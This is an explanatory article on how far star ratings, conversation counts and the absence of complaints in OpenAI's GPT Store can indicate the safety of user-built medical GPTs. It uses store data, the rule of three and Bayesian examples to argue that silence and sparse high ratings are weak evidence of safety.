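# Ratings, review counts and missing feedback as safety signals for user-built AI applications

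## User-built AI applications and the feedback their stores collect

A user-built AI application is one that a third party makes by configuring or extending a company's AI model and lists for others to use. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, a version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose, such as recommending hiking trails or answering questions about symptoms. OpenAI runs an online GPT Store, where people can use star ratings and usage counts to choose among custom GPTs, much as they do with phone apps.

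How well those numbers can guide people on safety matters most in medicine, where a bad answer can injure the person who follows it. Gizmodo reported that a custom GPT named DoctorGPT, which promised "evidence-based medical information and advice", had been used more than 25,000 times. It also reported that OpenAI had featured GPTs advertising medical advice on the store's front page, although OpenAI's policies prohibited tailored medical advice. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) identified 6,233 medical GPTs, meaning custom GPTs presented as giving health information or clinical help, through automated searches of the store for 171 medical keywords in January 2026, with irrelevant results removed by hand.

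### Building and publishing a custom GPT

A custom GPT runs on an OpenAI model, and making one takes no programming. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that the builder can describe the application in a chat and let ChatGPT draft it, or fill in a form. The core of the GPT is its written instructions, which apply to every conversation and set out what it should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. The builder can also add up to 20 files as reference material, switch on tools such as web search, and connect the GPT to outside services. For a medication adviser, the builder might supply only one paragraph of instructions and a prescribing guideline.

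OpenAI introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023 and opened the GPT Store on 10 January 2024, according to its *GPT Release Notes*. *Introducing the GPT Store* reports that users had made more than 3 million GPTs by then. Most never became active listings. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 159,000 active GPTs in the store a few weeks after it opened.

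To list a GPT, a builder had to make it public and verify either a name or a website. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, verification for a personal account can involve billing details or proof of owning a web domain, neither of which shows whether the builder knows medicine. At the launch, OpenAI also announced a review process with human and automated checks, and gave users a way to report GPTs that worried them. The company planned to pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. Six weeks later, VentureBeat described that revenue sharing as still elusive. Payment on those terms would have rewarded builders for engagement, even if their GPTs were inaccurate.

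### Stars, counts and private comments

The GPT Store had leaderboards but no user ratings for its first six weeks. On 22 February 2024, OpenAI added ratings, private feedback to builders, and an "About" page for every GPT showing its rating, category and conversation count (the number of chats people have started with it). According to VentureBeat, the feedback form had a one-to-five-star rating, a text box for an optional private email to the GPT's creator, and a checkbox for including the sender's address. The update did not include public written reviews, and TestingCatalog's *GPT Store now has social links, new about pages, and 5-star ratings* reported that OpenAI had no immediate plans for them.

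This arrangement shows visitors the score but not the reason for it. Suppose a user writes that a medical GPT recommended twice the safe dose of a drug. The next visitor sees, at most, a slightly lower average. The builder gets the comment, but OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* confirms that builders have no access to individual conversations with their GPTs. The builder therefore cannot check the comment against the chat, and has to guess what the GPT wrote if the comment is vague.

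Builders complained about this early on. In *GPT Reviews are here, but the implementation is not well thought out*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one participant had eight five-star ratings and two one-star ratings, an average of 4.2, and no idea what had gone wrong for the two unhappy users. In a medical GPT, those two low ratings could have come from people annoyed by a disclaimer or from people misled about a drug. The user who started the thread had found that the store accepted a rating only after several uses. They argued that this pushes scores upward, since someone disappointed on the first try has little reason to keep using the GPT until they can rate it. They also noticed that a GPT needed several ratings before the store displayed any, but could not work out how many. These are users' observations of a feature that was new at the time, and OpenAI may have changed the thresholds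 since.

Reporting a GPT is separate from rating it. A user can open the GPT's menu and report either the whole GPT or a single conversation, or press the thumbs-down under one message and choose "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI says these reports are for content that may break its terms of use or the law. A polite, confident but wrong answer about a drug interaction doesn't obviously fit that description, so some users who spot one will probably leave a star rating instead, or do nothing.

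The choice of channel matters because each channel reaches different people. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a GPT comes under scrutiny through the company's automated detection or through user reports, which automated systems and a trained team review. The document does not list low star ratings as a trigger. If OpenAI finds a problem, it can stop the GPT's distribution, and the builder can then fix the configuration or appeal.

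### What a prospective user can and cannot see

Someone deciding whether to trust a GPT has only a short public page to go on. According to OpenAI, the page can show the GPT's name, icon, description, category, capabilities, example prompts, details of the builder and "ratings if available". Over 90 per cent of the medical GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues collected had no rating. An unrated GPT is different from one that users rated badly, though neither gives a visitor much reason to trust it. The conversation count is rounded, for example to "10K", so it gives little more than the order of magnitude.

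The builder wrote most of that page, and it leaves out information that would help a sceptical visitor more. People who find a GPT through the store cannot open its settings, so they cannot read its instructions or check how old the "clinical guideline" behind it is. They also cannot read other users' comments, and OpenAI does not list a count of reports among the things a public page may show.

Ratings can also become outdated. A builder can rewrite a GPT's instructions after users have rated it, and when OpenAI withdraws a model, it moves the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. OpenAI notes that it retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026. A five-star rating from 2024 therefore reflects one person's satisfaction with answers from a different model, perhaps under different instructions. Even two ratings from the same week may be for answers from different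 models, because users can switch models within a GPT when their plan offers a choice.

### The retirement of custom GPTs and the move to plugins

OpenAI is now retiring GPTs. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*. Workspaces with a deferral approved by OpenAI have until 28 February 2027, as do those under FedRAMP, the United States government's security programme for cloud services. Holders of free and paid personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, but until retirement they can still use existing ones and, if their plan allows it, edit them. Affected Enterprise customers have been unable to create new GPTs since 26 October 2026.

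The transition covers every ChatGPT plan, but a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace follows the Enterprise timetable for all users. Someone on a free account may therefore lose a GPT on a schedule that OpenAI set for the builder's employer. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to whatever replaces it.

The replacement is the plugin, a package that can combine written instructions, reference files and connections to outside services. (OpenAI used the same name for an earlier, different product, which it discontinued in April 2024, as Coursera notes.) Januschewsky, who worked through the company's migration guidance on 7 December 2026, found that a GPT's instructions, files and connected apps carry over, but its public link and sharing settings do not. Each new plugin starts private, and the old GPT's page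 goes offline when the GPT is retired. Januschewsky's list of what transfers does not include ratings or conversation counts, so a GPT's reputation, deserved or not, appears to be lost along with its page.

ChatGPT's plugin directory replaced its app directory on 9 July 2026, according to Scrimba's *How to Install and Use a ChatGPT Plugin*. Visitors can read a plugin's description, see which skills and apps it includes, and browse categories such as "Popular" and "New & Noteworthy". OpenAI's long and detailed help page, *Plugins in ChatGPT*, mentions neither star ratings nor usage counts. Administrators can export the public catalogue as a spreadsheet, and OpenAI's list of its contents includes developers, versions, dates added and verification status, but no rating. The help page may omit a small feature, but on this evidence the directory does not show users what others thought of a plugin.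 The "Popular" category is presumably based on some measure of use, which the page does not explain.

The directory shows OpenAI's own assessment of some plugins through an "OpenAI Verified" badge. For this programme, OpenAI works with selected developers to review plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness. This is separate from the review that plugins go through when developers submit them for public listing.

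Plugins can also make it harder for people to know which application they are using. People open a custom GPT by name, so they know whose advice they are reading, but ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant to a request. Workspace administrators can also install a plugin for every eligible member. A nurse who gets a strange answer at work may not know that a plugin contributed to it, let alone which one, and so can hardly be expected to rate the plugin.

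### Agent skills and their marketplaces

Many plugins contain an agent skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads to do a task. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide its author last checked on 4 December 2026, describes skills as the common replacement across ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Google plans to replace Gems, its counterpart to custom GPTs, with skills no earlier than March 2027 for businesses and June 2027 for education. Google and Microsoft both use the SKILL.md file format for their skills.

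A shared format makes a skill easier to distribute through many channels. The GPT Store was a single shop run by OpenAI, which also supplied the underlying model, and all its ratings were collected in one place. A marketplace for skills or plugins can be much less centralised. In ChatGPT, OpenAI lets workspace administrators import a marketplace from GitHub, a site where programmers host code. Such a marketplace is just a catalogue file listing the plugins to import, which ChatGPT can synchronise daily. An employee who receives a skill this way may never visit a page where anyone could leave a rating. If the same skill is listed in five catalogues, complaints about it may go to five different administrators, none of whom sees enough of them to notice a pattern.

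### Quality, safety and the reporting chain

Here, quality means that an application is useful and accurate, and safety means that it does not cause serious harm. The two overlap, since a wrong answer about a drug is a failure of both, but they differ often enough that a measure of one can mislead about the other. A medical GPT that sends every user to a doctor is fairly safe and nearly useless. A GPT that pleases 995 users out of 1,000 and gives the other five advice that could put them in hospital is more worrying. If those five realise what happened and give it one star, while the other 995 give it five, the average is 4.98. That average is a fair summary of customer satisfaction but close to worthless as a safety measure, because serious harm is usually rare and rare events barely change an average. OpenAI makes a related distinction for plugins when it cautions that the Verified badge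 does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review.

In the example, all five victims knew they had received bad advice and acted on it, which is optimistic. In practice, a harmful answer leads to a correction only if every step of the reporting chain happens in turn: use, noticing, reporting, counting and action. Suppose a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, uses a medical GPT to ask whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and gets a yes. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. He must then notice that the answer was wrong, which is hard, since he asked because he did not know. If his back improves and he happens not to bleed, he may well give the GPT five stars. If he does find out, perhaps from a pharmacist a week later, he has to leave a low rating, write to the builder or file a report. The store has to register what he sent in a form that somebody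 will see, and the builder or OpenAI has to change the GPT or take it down. If any step fails, the listing stays as it was.

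## Why most user-built applications have no ratings

Most medical GPTs barely reach the first step of the reporting chain because so few people use them. Of the 6,233 that Ogundoyin and colleagues collected between 20 and 22 January 2026, 5,334 (85.58 per cent) had about 100 conversations or fewer, and 5,660 (90.81 per cent) had no rating. By then the store had been open for two years, and users had been able to rate GPTs for almost 23 months.

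| Conversations shown | Medical GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 1,662 | 26.67% |
| 10–100 | 3,672 | 58.91% |
| 200–900 | 541 | 8.68% |
| 1,000–5,000 | 237 | 3.80% |
| 10,000–50,000 | 106 | 1.70% |
| 100,000–4,000,000 | 15 | 0.24% |

The bands have gaps because the store rounds its counts. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, give the example of 323,124 conversations shown as "300K+". If the store rounds small counts down in the same way, a GPT in the 10–100 band could have had up to 199 conversations, which is still not many.

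Ratings are also rare among GPTs in general. Zhao and colleagues analysed a dataset of about 334,000 GPTs of all kinds from early 2024 and found that 90.78 per cent had no rating, almost exactly the share among medical GPTs two years later. The early figure is easy to explain, because the dataset was last updated on 19 March 2024, less than four weeks after OpenAI introduced ratings, but that explanation does not apply to the later figure. Use had also spread in the meantime, if the two groups are at all comparable. Only 28.5 per cent of the GPTs in the early dataset had more than 10 conversations, while 73 per cent of the medical GPTs had at least 10. But going from a handful of conversations to a few dozen apparently does little to make a GPT more likely to have a rating.

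Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed two independent catalogues of GPTs during 2024 for *A First Look at GPT Apps*. In both, over 80 per cent of GPTs had no rating, and over 80 per cent had no more than about 100 conversations.

None of these counts covers every GPT. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest independent catalogue listed 798,000 GPTs in March 2024, when users had made more than 3 million. Su and colleagues suggest that many of the missing GPTs were private. Any public GPTs that the catalogues missed were probably obscure, so the unrated share might well be even larger in a complete count.

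### Publishing costs almost nothing

The GPT Store had no shelf space to fill, so it lacked one reason a physical shop has to turn away products that nobody wants. In the store's early months, anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription could build and publish GPTs. Making one could take as little as a paragraph of instructions, and each additional GPT took no more effort than the first.

Some builders published GPTs in bulk. One author accounted for 690 of the medical GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues found, or 11.07 per cent. Even if that author had started on the day OpenAI introduced GPTs, they would have averaged six a week, which leaves little time for testing medical advice. The 20 most prolific authors published 1,620 medical GPTs, about 26 per cent of the total. In the early dataset of the whole store, 10 of the 131,000 authors had each published more than 1,000 GPTs.

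At the other extreme, 3,346 of the medical GPTs came from developers who had published only one. (The paper reports this as 53.68 per cent of developers, but 3,346 is 53.68 per cent of the GPTs.) Many of these were probably experiments that their developers soon abandoned. In the catalogues that Zhang and colleagues followed, only a quarter of GPTs were ever updated.

Because GPTs are easy to publish, the store also contains near-duplicates that compete for the same users. Zhang and colleagues searched the store for the 10,000 most popular GPTs and found that more than 700 shared a name and an almost identical description with at least one other GPT. They also compared the hidden instructions of popular GPTs and found developers who had published several small variations on one idea, such as one GPT for translating into English and another for translating into Chinese.

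Duplication like this can leave a useful GPT without a rating even when there is demand for it. Suppose 400 people want help understanding their blood test results. If they all use the same GPT, a few will probably rate it. If they are spread evenly over eight near-identical GPTs, each gets 50 users and perhaps no ratings. Conversation counts don't help the next person choose either, since over three quarters of the lookalikes that Zhang and colleagues compared were within 100 conversations of each other.

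### A few applications get most of the use

Many people build GPTs, but a small share of GPTs gets most of the use. In the independent catalogues, the top 1 per cent of GPTs received 90 per cent of daily interactions. In the early whole-store dataset, the top dozen GPTs in each category on the store's front page accounted for about a third of all recorded conversations.

Medical GPTs follow the same pattern. Ogundoyin and colleagues estimate total interactions at between 148,761 and 11.40 million. The lower figure appears to be the total number of reviews, and the upper one the total number of conversations. Fifteen GPTs were in the band with at least 100,000 conversations each, and the top of that band suggests the busiest had about 4 million. On those figures, the 15 had at least 5.4 million conversations, nearly half the total, and the other 6,218 GPTs had the rest.

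Part of the explanation is how people find GPTs. The store has never offered a complete list. Visitors see the leading GPTs in each category or run a search, which returns up to ten related results, according to Zhang and colleagues. *LaQual* (2025), which proposes an automated way to evaluate such applications, notes that their stores use ratings, usage statistics and conversation counts as important factors in ranking and recommendation. So a new GPT for thyroid patients, with no conversations or ratings, starts near the bottom. Few people see it there, so it gains few of either and stays near the bottom, whether its advice is excellent or dangerous. Its builder can bring in users from elsewhere, such as a clinic's website, but most builders have no such audience.

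### Few users leave a rating

Even people who do use a GPT seldom rate it. The best evidence comes from Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They took a random 5 per cent sample of a dataset covering the whole store and collected up-to-date figures for the 14,904 GPTs in it that were still accessible. These had 17,975,112 conversations and 119,139 reviews, or about one review for every 151 conversations. (A "review" here is a star rating.)

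The rate had fallen since March 2024, when the same sample had one review for every 49 conversations. Between the two dates, the sample gained about 15.5 million conversations but only about 67,600 reviews, or roughly one for every 229 conversations. This ratio is inexact because 1,813 of the original GPTs had disappeared by the second date. Perhaps the novelty of rating wore off, or a growing share of conversations came from regular users who had already left a rating.

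Regular users also make these figures harder to interpret. A person can have dozens of conversations with a GPT but, as far as builders could tell, leave only one rating, which they can later change. If the average user has five conversations, one rating per 151 conversations means about one user in 30 leaves a rating. The share of users who leave a rating must therefore be higher than 1 in 151, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much higher without knowing the true average.

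For medical GPTs, the totals above imply about one review per 77 conversations, roughly twice the rate for the store as a whole. A single GPT may account for the difference. The top band of review counts goes up to 100,000, and the top band of conversation counts goes up to 4 million. If one GPT reached both maximums, the others together received about one review per 150 conversations, in line with the store as a whole.

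### The rules for leaving and showing a rating

The store itself may have made ratings scarcer. Builders noticed that a person had to use a GPT several times before they could rate it, and that a GPT needed several ratings before its score appeared. Their forum thread also describes a pop-up that appeared once someone had used a GPT enough. It accepted stars but no comment, and trying to add a comment afterwards produced the error "Too many requests".

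OpenAI has not confirmed either threshold in its public guidance. Its release notes describe ratings as feedback for builders and a signal for other users, without setting any conditions, and its publishing guide mentions only "ratings if available". The builders' account is still plausible because other marketplaces have similar rules. One example is monday.com's marketplace for apps that extend its work-management software. According to its developer guide, *Ratings and reviews*, an app needs at least five reviews before its average rating appears on its marketplace card. The company says this is meant to protect apps' ratings from damage. That is fair to developers, but under a similar rule, a medical GPT's first four reviews would not produce a public score, even if all four were warnings.

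If the GPT Store has such a minimum, it must be below ten, since 231 medical GPTs showed a score based on fewer than ten reviews. A minimum would also mean that some "unrated" GPTs have ratings that visitors cannot see.

Low use, infrequent rating and a modest minimum number of ratings for a score would together be enough to explain why nine in ten medical GPTs have no score. At one rating per 150 conversations, a GPT with 100 conversations would average less than one rating, and it would need about 750 conversations to collect five. Of the medical GPTs, 899 had at least 200 conversations, 573 had a score, and 358 had at least 1,000 conversations. If the scores belong mainly to the most-used GPTs, the level of use that separates GPTs with scores from those without is between 200 and 1,000 conversations, which is consistent with the estimate of 750.

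### Unrated does not mean low-rated

Only 573 of the 6,233 medical GPTs had a visible rating, and 571 of those averaged above 3 stars. Ogundoyin and colleagues mistake this shortage of ratings for a shortage of good ones when they call the quality indicators weak "even among the reviewed GPTs". They cite the 571 as only 9.16 per cent, but that is a share of all medical GPTs, including the 5,660 with no visible rating. The last column of the table below gives the shares among rated GPTs alone.

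| Average rating | Medical GPTs | Share of all | Share of rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,660 | 90.81% | – |
| 1.0–1.9 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 2.0–2.9 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3.0–3.9 | 35 | 0.56% | 6.1% |
| 4.0–4.9 | 491 | 7.88% | 85.7% |
| 5.0 | 45 | 0.72% | 7.9% |

Among rated medical GPTs, 99.7 per cent score at least 3 stars and 93.5 per cent score at least 4, so the users who leave ratings are, on average, very pleased. A patient who avoided every medical GPT with a score below 3 would rule out two of the 6,233. A patient who required a score of at least 4 would have 536 to choose from and would rule out thousands of others simply because they had no score.

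Many of these high scores are also based on very few reviews. Of the 573 rated GPTs, 231 (40 per cent) had fewer than ten reviews, and only 58 had 200 or more.

Treating a missing rating as a low one can distort statistical results too. Zhang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between a GPT's rating and its number of ratings, and conclude that highly rated GPTs tend to get more feedback. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and a value of 1 means they agree perfectly. Suppose the calculation counted unrated GPTs as having zero stars and zero ratings. With 80 per cent of GPTs tied for last place in both rankings, the correlation would be about 0.98 even if stars and number of ratings were unrelated among the rated GPTs. The reported 0.96 may therefore reflect little more than the fact that GPTs without ratings have no score. Testing whether better-liked GPTs attract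 more feedback would require excluding the unrated ones.

### Why the scores cluster at the top

Some medical GPTs surely score so highly because they are very good, but that can't be the whole explanation, because about a quarter of the GPTs sampled in the same paper did poorly on its accuracy tests. Another reason is that the people who rate a GPT are not a random sample of its potential users, or even of its actual users.

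Selection starts before anyone uses a GPT, because people choose applications they expect to like. Someone who distrusts AI for medical questions is unlikely to open a GPT for interpreting symptoms, so their scepticism never affects its score. Those who open it have usually seen its name and description and thought it sounded useful.

After one conversation, a user disappointed by a GPT can easily return to ordinary ChatGPT or try a similar GPT. As builders pointed out, requiring several uses before a user can rate a GPT would therefore exclude most disappointed users from the score.

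People who are delighted or angry have a reason to leave a rating, but someone who found a GPT fairly helpful has little motivation to open a menu and give it three stars. On many review sites, this produces a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and little in between.

A made-up example shows how much these effects can raise a score. Suppose 1,000 people try a medical GPT, and 400 would give it five stars, 400 three stars and 200 one star. If everyone rated it, the average would be 3.4. But only half of the satisfied users come back often enough to rate it, along with a quarter of the lukewarm ones and 5 per cent of the unhappy ones. That leaves 200, 100 and 10 people. If 10 per cent of the remaining satisfied users, 2 per cent of the lukewarm ones and 20 per cent of the unhappy ones leave a rating, the GPT gets 20 five-star ratings, 2 three-star ratings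 and 2 one-star ratings, for an average of 4.5. The remaining unhappy users are twice as likely as the satisfied ones to leave a rating, but 190 of the original 200 stopped using the GPT before they had the chance.

There is good evidence that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post reviews. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2020) compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 major platforms and found that most reviews on most platforms were highly polarised. They used the reviews, experiments and surveys to confirm that this selection occurs and that it makes reviews less informative. Polarisation varied between platforms depending on how selective customers were about reviewing. The study did not cover GPTs, but a store that gets one rating for every 151 conversations seems to have quite selective reviewers.

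An average rating also hides polarisation. The forum builder's eight fives and two ones average 4.2, the same as eight fours and two fives.

More ratings do not seem to bring the averages down. In the 5 per cent sample of the whole store, the mean rating was 4.14 in March 2024 and 4.13 when Ogundoyin and colleagues updated the figures for their 2025 study, although the number of reviews had more than doubled. GPTs' scores also moved closer to that high average, with the standard deviation falling from 1.09 to 0.66.

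Average ratings also vary little between categories of GPT. Zhao and colleagues found that every category in the store averaged between 3.77 and 4.30 stars, with education the highest and image generation the lowest. Image generators may rate lower because anyone can see when a picture has come out wrong, whereas a student who is taught something false may still be satisfied.

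## What silence and a handful of ratings can show

If nobody has complained about an application, it may be harmless, or its users may have missed its mistakes or not reported them. The lack of complaints is stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous application would have drawn many by the same point. That expected number depends on the number of conversations, n, and three rates from the reporting chain. The hazard rate, h, is the share of conversations that contain an answer that could cause harm. The recognition rate, r, is the share of harmful answers that the user recognises as wrong. The reporting rate, w, is the share of recognised harmful answers that lead to a low rating or a complaint.

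### The chance of hearing nothing

A conversation produces a complaint only if the answer is harmful (probability h), the user recognises the harm (probability r) and the user then reports it (probability w). The chance of no complaint is therefore 1 − h·r·w for one conversation and (1 − h·r·w)^n for n independent conversations.

An invented medical GPT gives a harmful answer in 2 per cent of conversations (h). Users recognise 10 per cent of those answers as harmful (r) and complain about 1 per cent of the ones they recognise (w). These rates multiply to 0.00002, or an average of one complaint per 50,000 conversations. After 100 conversations, the GPT has given about two harmful answers, and the chance that nobody has complained is 0.998. After 100,000 conversations, it has given about 2,000 harmful answers. Users have recognised about 200 of them and made an average of two complaints. The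 chance of no complaints is still about 0.135, so roughly one in seven such GPTs would have none.

The conclusion to draw from a clean record also depends on how common dangerous applications are. Suppose a store has 1,000 applications, of which 200 are unsafe in exactly this way and 800 never give a harmful answer. After 100 conversations each, all 800 safe applications are silent, and so are nearly all of the 200 unsafe ones. A silent application still has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the same as before anyone used it. After 100,000 conversations each, only about 27 of the unsafe applications remain silent, alongside the 800 safe ones, so the chance that a silent application is unsafe has fallen to 27 in 827, or about 3 per cent.

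Statisticians summarise this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the application is unsafe divided by its probability if the application is safe. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. The safe applications here are always silent, so the ratio is 0.998 in the first case and 0.135 in the second. The prior odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, so the new odds in the second case are 0.25 × 0.135, or about 0.034, which corresponds to the same probability of about 3 per cent.

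| Conversations, no complaints | Likelihood ratio | Chance the application is unsafe | 95% upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 20.0% | None |
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 19.7% | None |
| 10,000 | 0.819 | 17.0% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.135 | 3.3% | 3% |

(The last column uses the rule of three, explained below.)

Most of the medical GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues collected belong in the top row, and only 15 had at least 100,000 conversations. At the rates in this example, silence would be strong evidence of safety for at most those 15, which are also the least likely to have no feedback.

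So far, every complaint in the example has been about a harmful answer, but real users also complain about disclaimers and slow replies. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to one of these other complaints, a safe application with 100,000 conversations will have about 10 complaints and the unsafe one about 12. Either application is very unlikely to have none. The number of complaints also barely helps to tell them apart, since an application with exactly 10 still has a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. To judge safety better, somebody has to read the complaints and find the two about dangerous advice, which is impossible if they are star ratings without text.

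### The rule of three

Doctors have a similar problem when an operation or a drug has not yet injured anyone. Hanley and Lippman-Hand offered a shortcut in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If none of n patients had the event, one can be 95 per cent confident that its risk is at most 3/n. For example, if none of 300 patients had a serious reaction, the risk is at most 1 per cent at that confidence level.

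*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) sets out the derivation for surgeons, starting from the same formula as the silence model. If the risk is p, the chance that n independent patients all avoid the adverse event is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent, because any higher risk would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above 30 this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Even for 20 patients, the shortcut gives 15 per cent and the exact formula gives about 14.

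Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A bound of 12% corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients. The team thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call a technique the method of choice based on a single study like that.

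A surgeon can hardly overlook the loss of a limb, so each patient is a chance to observe the event. But most harmful answers from user-built applications never lead to complaints. An absence of complaints therefore bounds the complaint rate, h·r·w, and only indirectly bounds h. If h·r·w is at most 3/n, then h is at most 3/(n·r·w).

In the example, r × w is 0.001. With n = 100, the formula gives 30, or 3,000 per cent, which is uninformative because h cannot exceed 100 per cent. The bound drops below 100 per cent only after about 3,000 silent conversations. It reaches 3 per cent at 100,000 silent conversations, the same bound that 100 conversations would give if an expert had checked every answer and found nothing wrong. A bound of 3 per cent still does not rule out the unsafe GPT in the example, whose true hazard rate is 2 per cent.

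Medical researchers distinguish between looking for harm and waiting to hear about it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing evidence on harms, says that when a study reports no adverse events, reviewers should ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients were studied and for how long. In drug safety, the n in the rule of three is the number of patients studied. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies to use the rule for some side effects that turn up only after a drug is on sale, and not to calculate their frequency from voluntary reports. A conversation count on a store page is not equivalent to the n in a trial, because nobody examined those conversations for harm.

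### An upper bound is not an estimate

The rule of three gives the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, which can be far above the likely risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's risk. Neither this bound nor the observed rate of zero is a sensible guess at the new agent's risk.

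Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what people knew beforehand. In their example, an expert expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95 per cent sure that it is less than five times as risky. Those beliefs carry about as much information as having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 new patients makes 0.042 reactions in 195, an estimated risk of about 0.02 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the starting beliefs, because 167 patients provide little information about an event that rare. They also show that several supposedly neutral starting points give very different answers when the count is zero.

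Medical GPTs have no old agent with a well-measured risk to use as a starting point. The nearest equivalent would be test results for similar GPTs. Someone who first estimated a 20 per cent chance that a GPT was unsafe should still estimate about 20 per cent after 100 silent conversations, because almost everything they know about it comes from that first estimate.

Using an upper bound as an estimate can also lead to the wrong decision when a first complaint arrives. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, her father and his colleagues needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gave at most 3 in 13,000, which put the chance at 1.8 per cent. Their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, put it at 5.3 per cent, so the seemingly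 cautious upper bound had understated the risk. A platform that uses an upper bound for how often users complain without cause will likewise be too quick to dismiss the first complaint about a GPT.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model treats every conversation as an independent chance of a complaint, but in practice many conversations come from the same people. Suppose 40 nurses on a ward account for all of a GPT's 10,000 conversations. An average r × w of 0.001 could mean that everyone has a small chance of catching and reporting a bad answer, or that one person in a thousand always does so and the rest never do. In the second case, there is a 96 per cent chance that none of the 40 would ever report a bad answer, however many conversations they have. The independent model put the chance of no complaints at 82 per cent.

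In *Missing data as data*, Basiri and Brunsdon (2022) warn about this kind of mistake with volunteered data. They argue that anyone applying the rule of three should use the effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. This can be much smaller than the number of records.

The result is even more sensitive to r. If users recognise one harmful answer in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the example GPT will draw one complaint per 5 million conversations. After 100,000 silent conversations, the probability that it is unsafe is 19.7 per cent, barely below the starting probability, and there is no upper bound on h. As r approaches zero, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 for any realistic number of conversations. The value of r may be high for a GPT that gives obviously absurd advice but close to zero for one that misstates a dose by a plausible amount. The evidence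 on what patients can recognise is not encouraging.

Nobody deciding whether to trust a GPT knows its r, and using an average can be misleading. Suppose that half of the unsafe applications make mistakes that users recognise 10 per cent of the time, while the other half make mistakes that users never recognise. Silent conversations gradually rule out the first kind, but they can't distinguish the second kind from safe applications. Even after unlimited silent conversations, the chance that an application is unsafe falls only from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

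Basiri and Brunsdon describe a similar mixture in crime data. If researchers count burglaries from insurance claims, a district with no claims may have had no burglaries, or its residents may have had no insurance. Poorer households are less likely to be insured, so burglaries of their homes can be missing from the data. Basiri and Brunsdon suggest a zero-inflated model, which includes a separate probability that a count is zero because the events could not enter the data, and they propose linking that probability to other information, such as local deprivation. A store could similarly treat silence about a symptom checker used by worried patients differently from silence about a tool used by pharmacists.

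Visitors to the GPT Store see only ratings, so their w is lower than OpenAI's, and the same silence is weaker evidence for them. Their w would be lower still if the store required a minimum number of ratings before showing a score.

A lack of any ratings can be evidence that the feedback channel is not working. The sample of the whole store described earlier had one rating for every 151 conversations, so a GPT with 10,000 conversations should have about 66. If it has none, the most likely explanation is that something about its users or the way they reach it stops them from rating. This affects harmed users as much as satisfied ones, so the lack of low ratings is less reassuring.

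### Averaging a few ratings with many

A few ratings are better than none, but luck can move their average a long way. The usual remedy is a weighted average that mixes an application's own ratings with the store's average. It works like the contrast-agent calculation, in which earlier knowledge counted as a number of patients already seen. Here it counts as a number of ratings already received:

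Adjusted score = (store mean × weight + sum of the application's ratings) ÷ (weight + number of ratings)

If the store mean is 4.3 and is given the weight of 20 ratings, an application with three five-star ratings has an adjusted score of (86 + 15) ÷ 23, or 4.39. An application that averages 4.6 over 400 ratings scores (86 + 1,840) ÷ 420, or 4.59. The second ranks above the first, although its raw average is lower. The first would need 14 ratings, all five-star, to overtake it.

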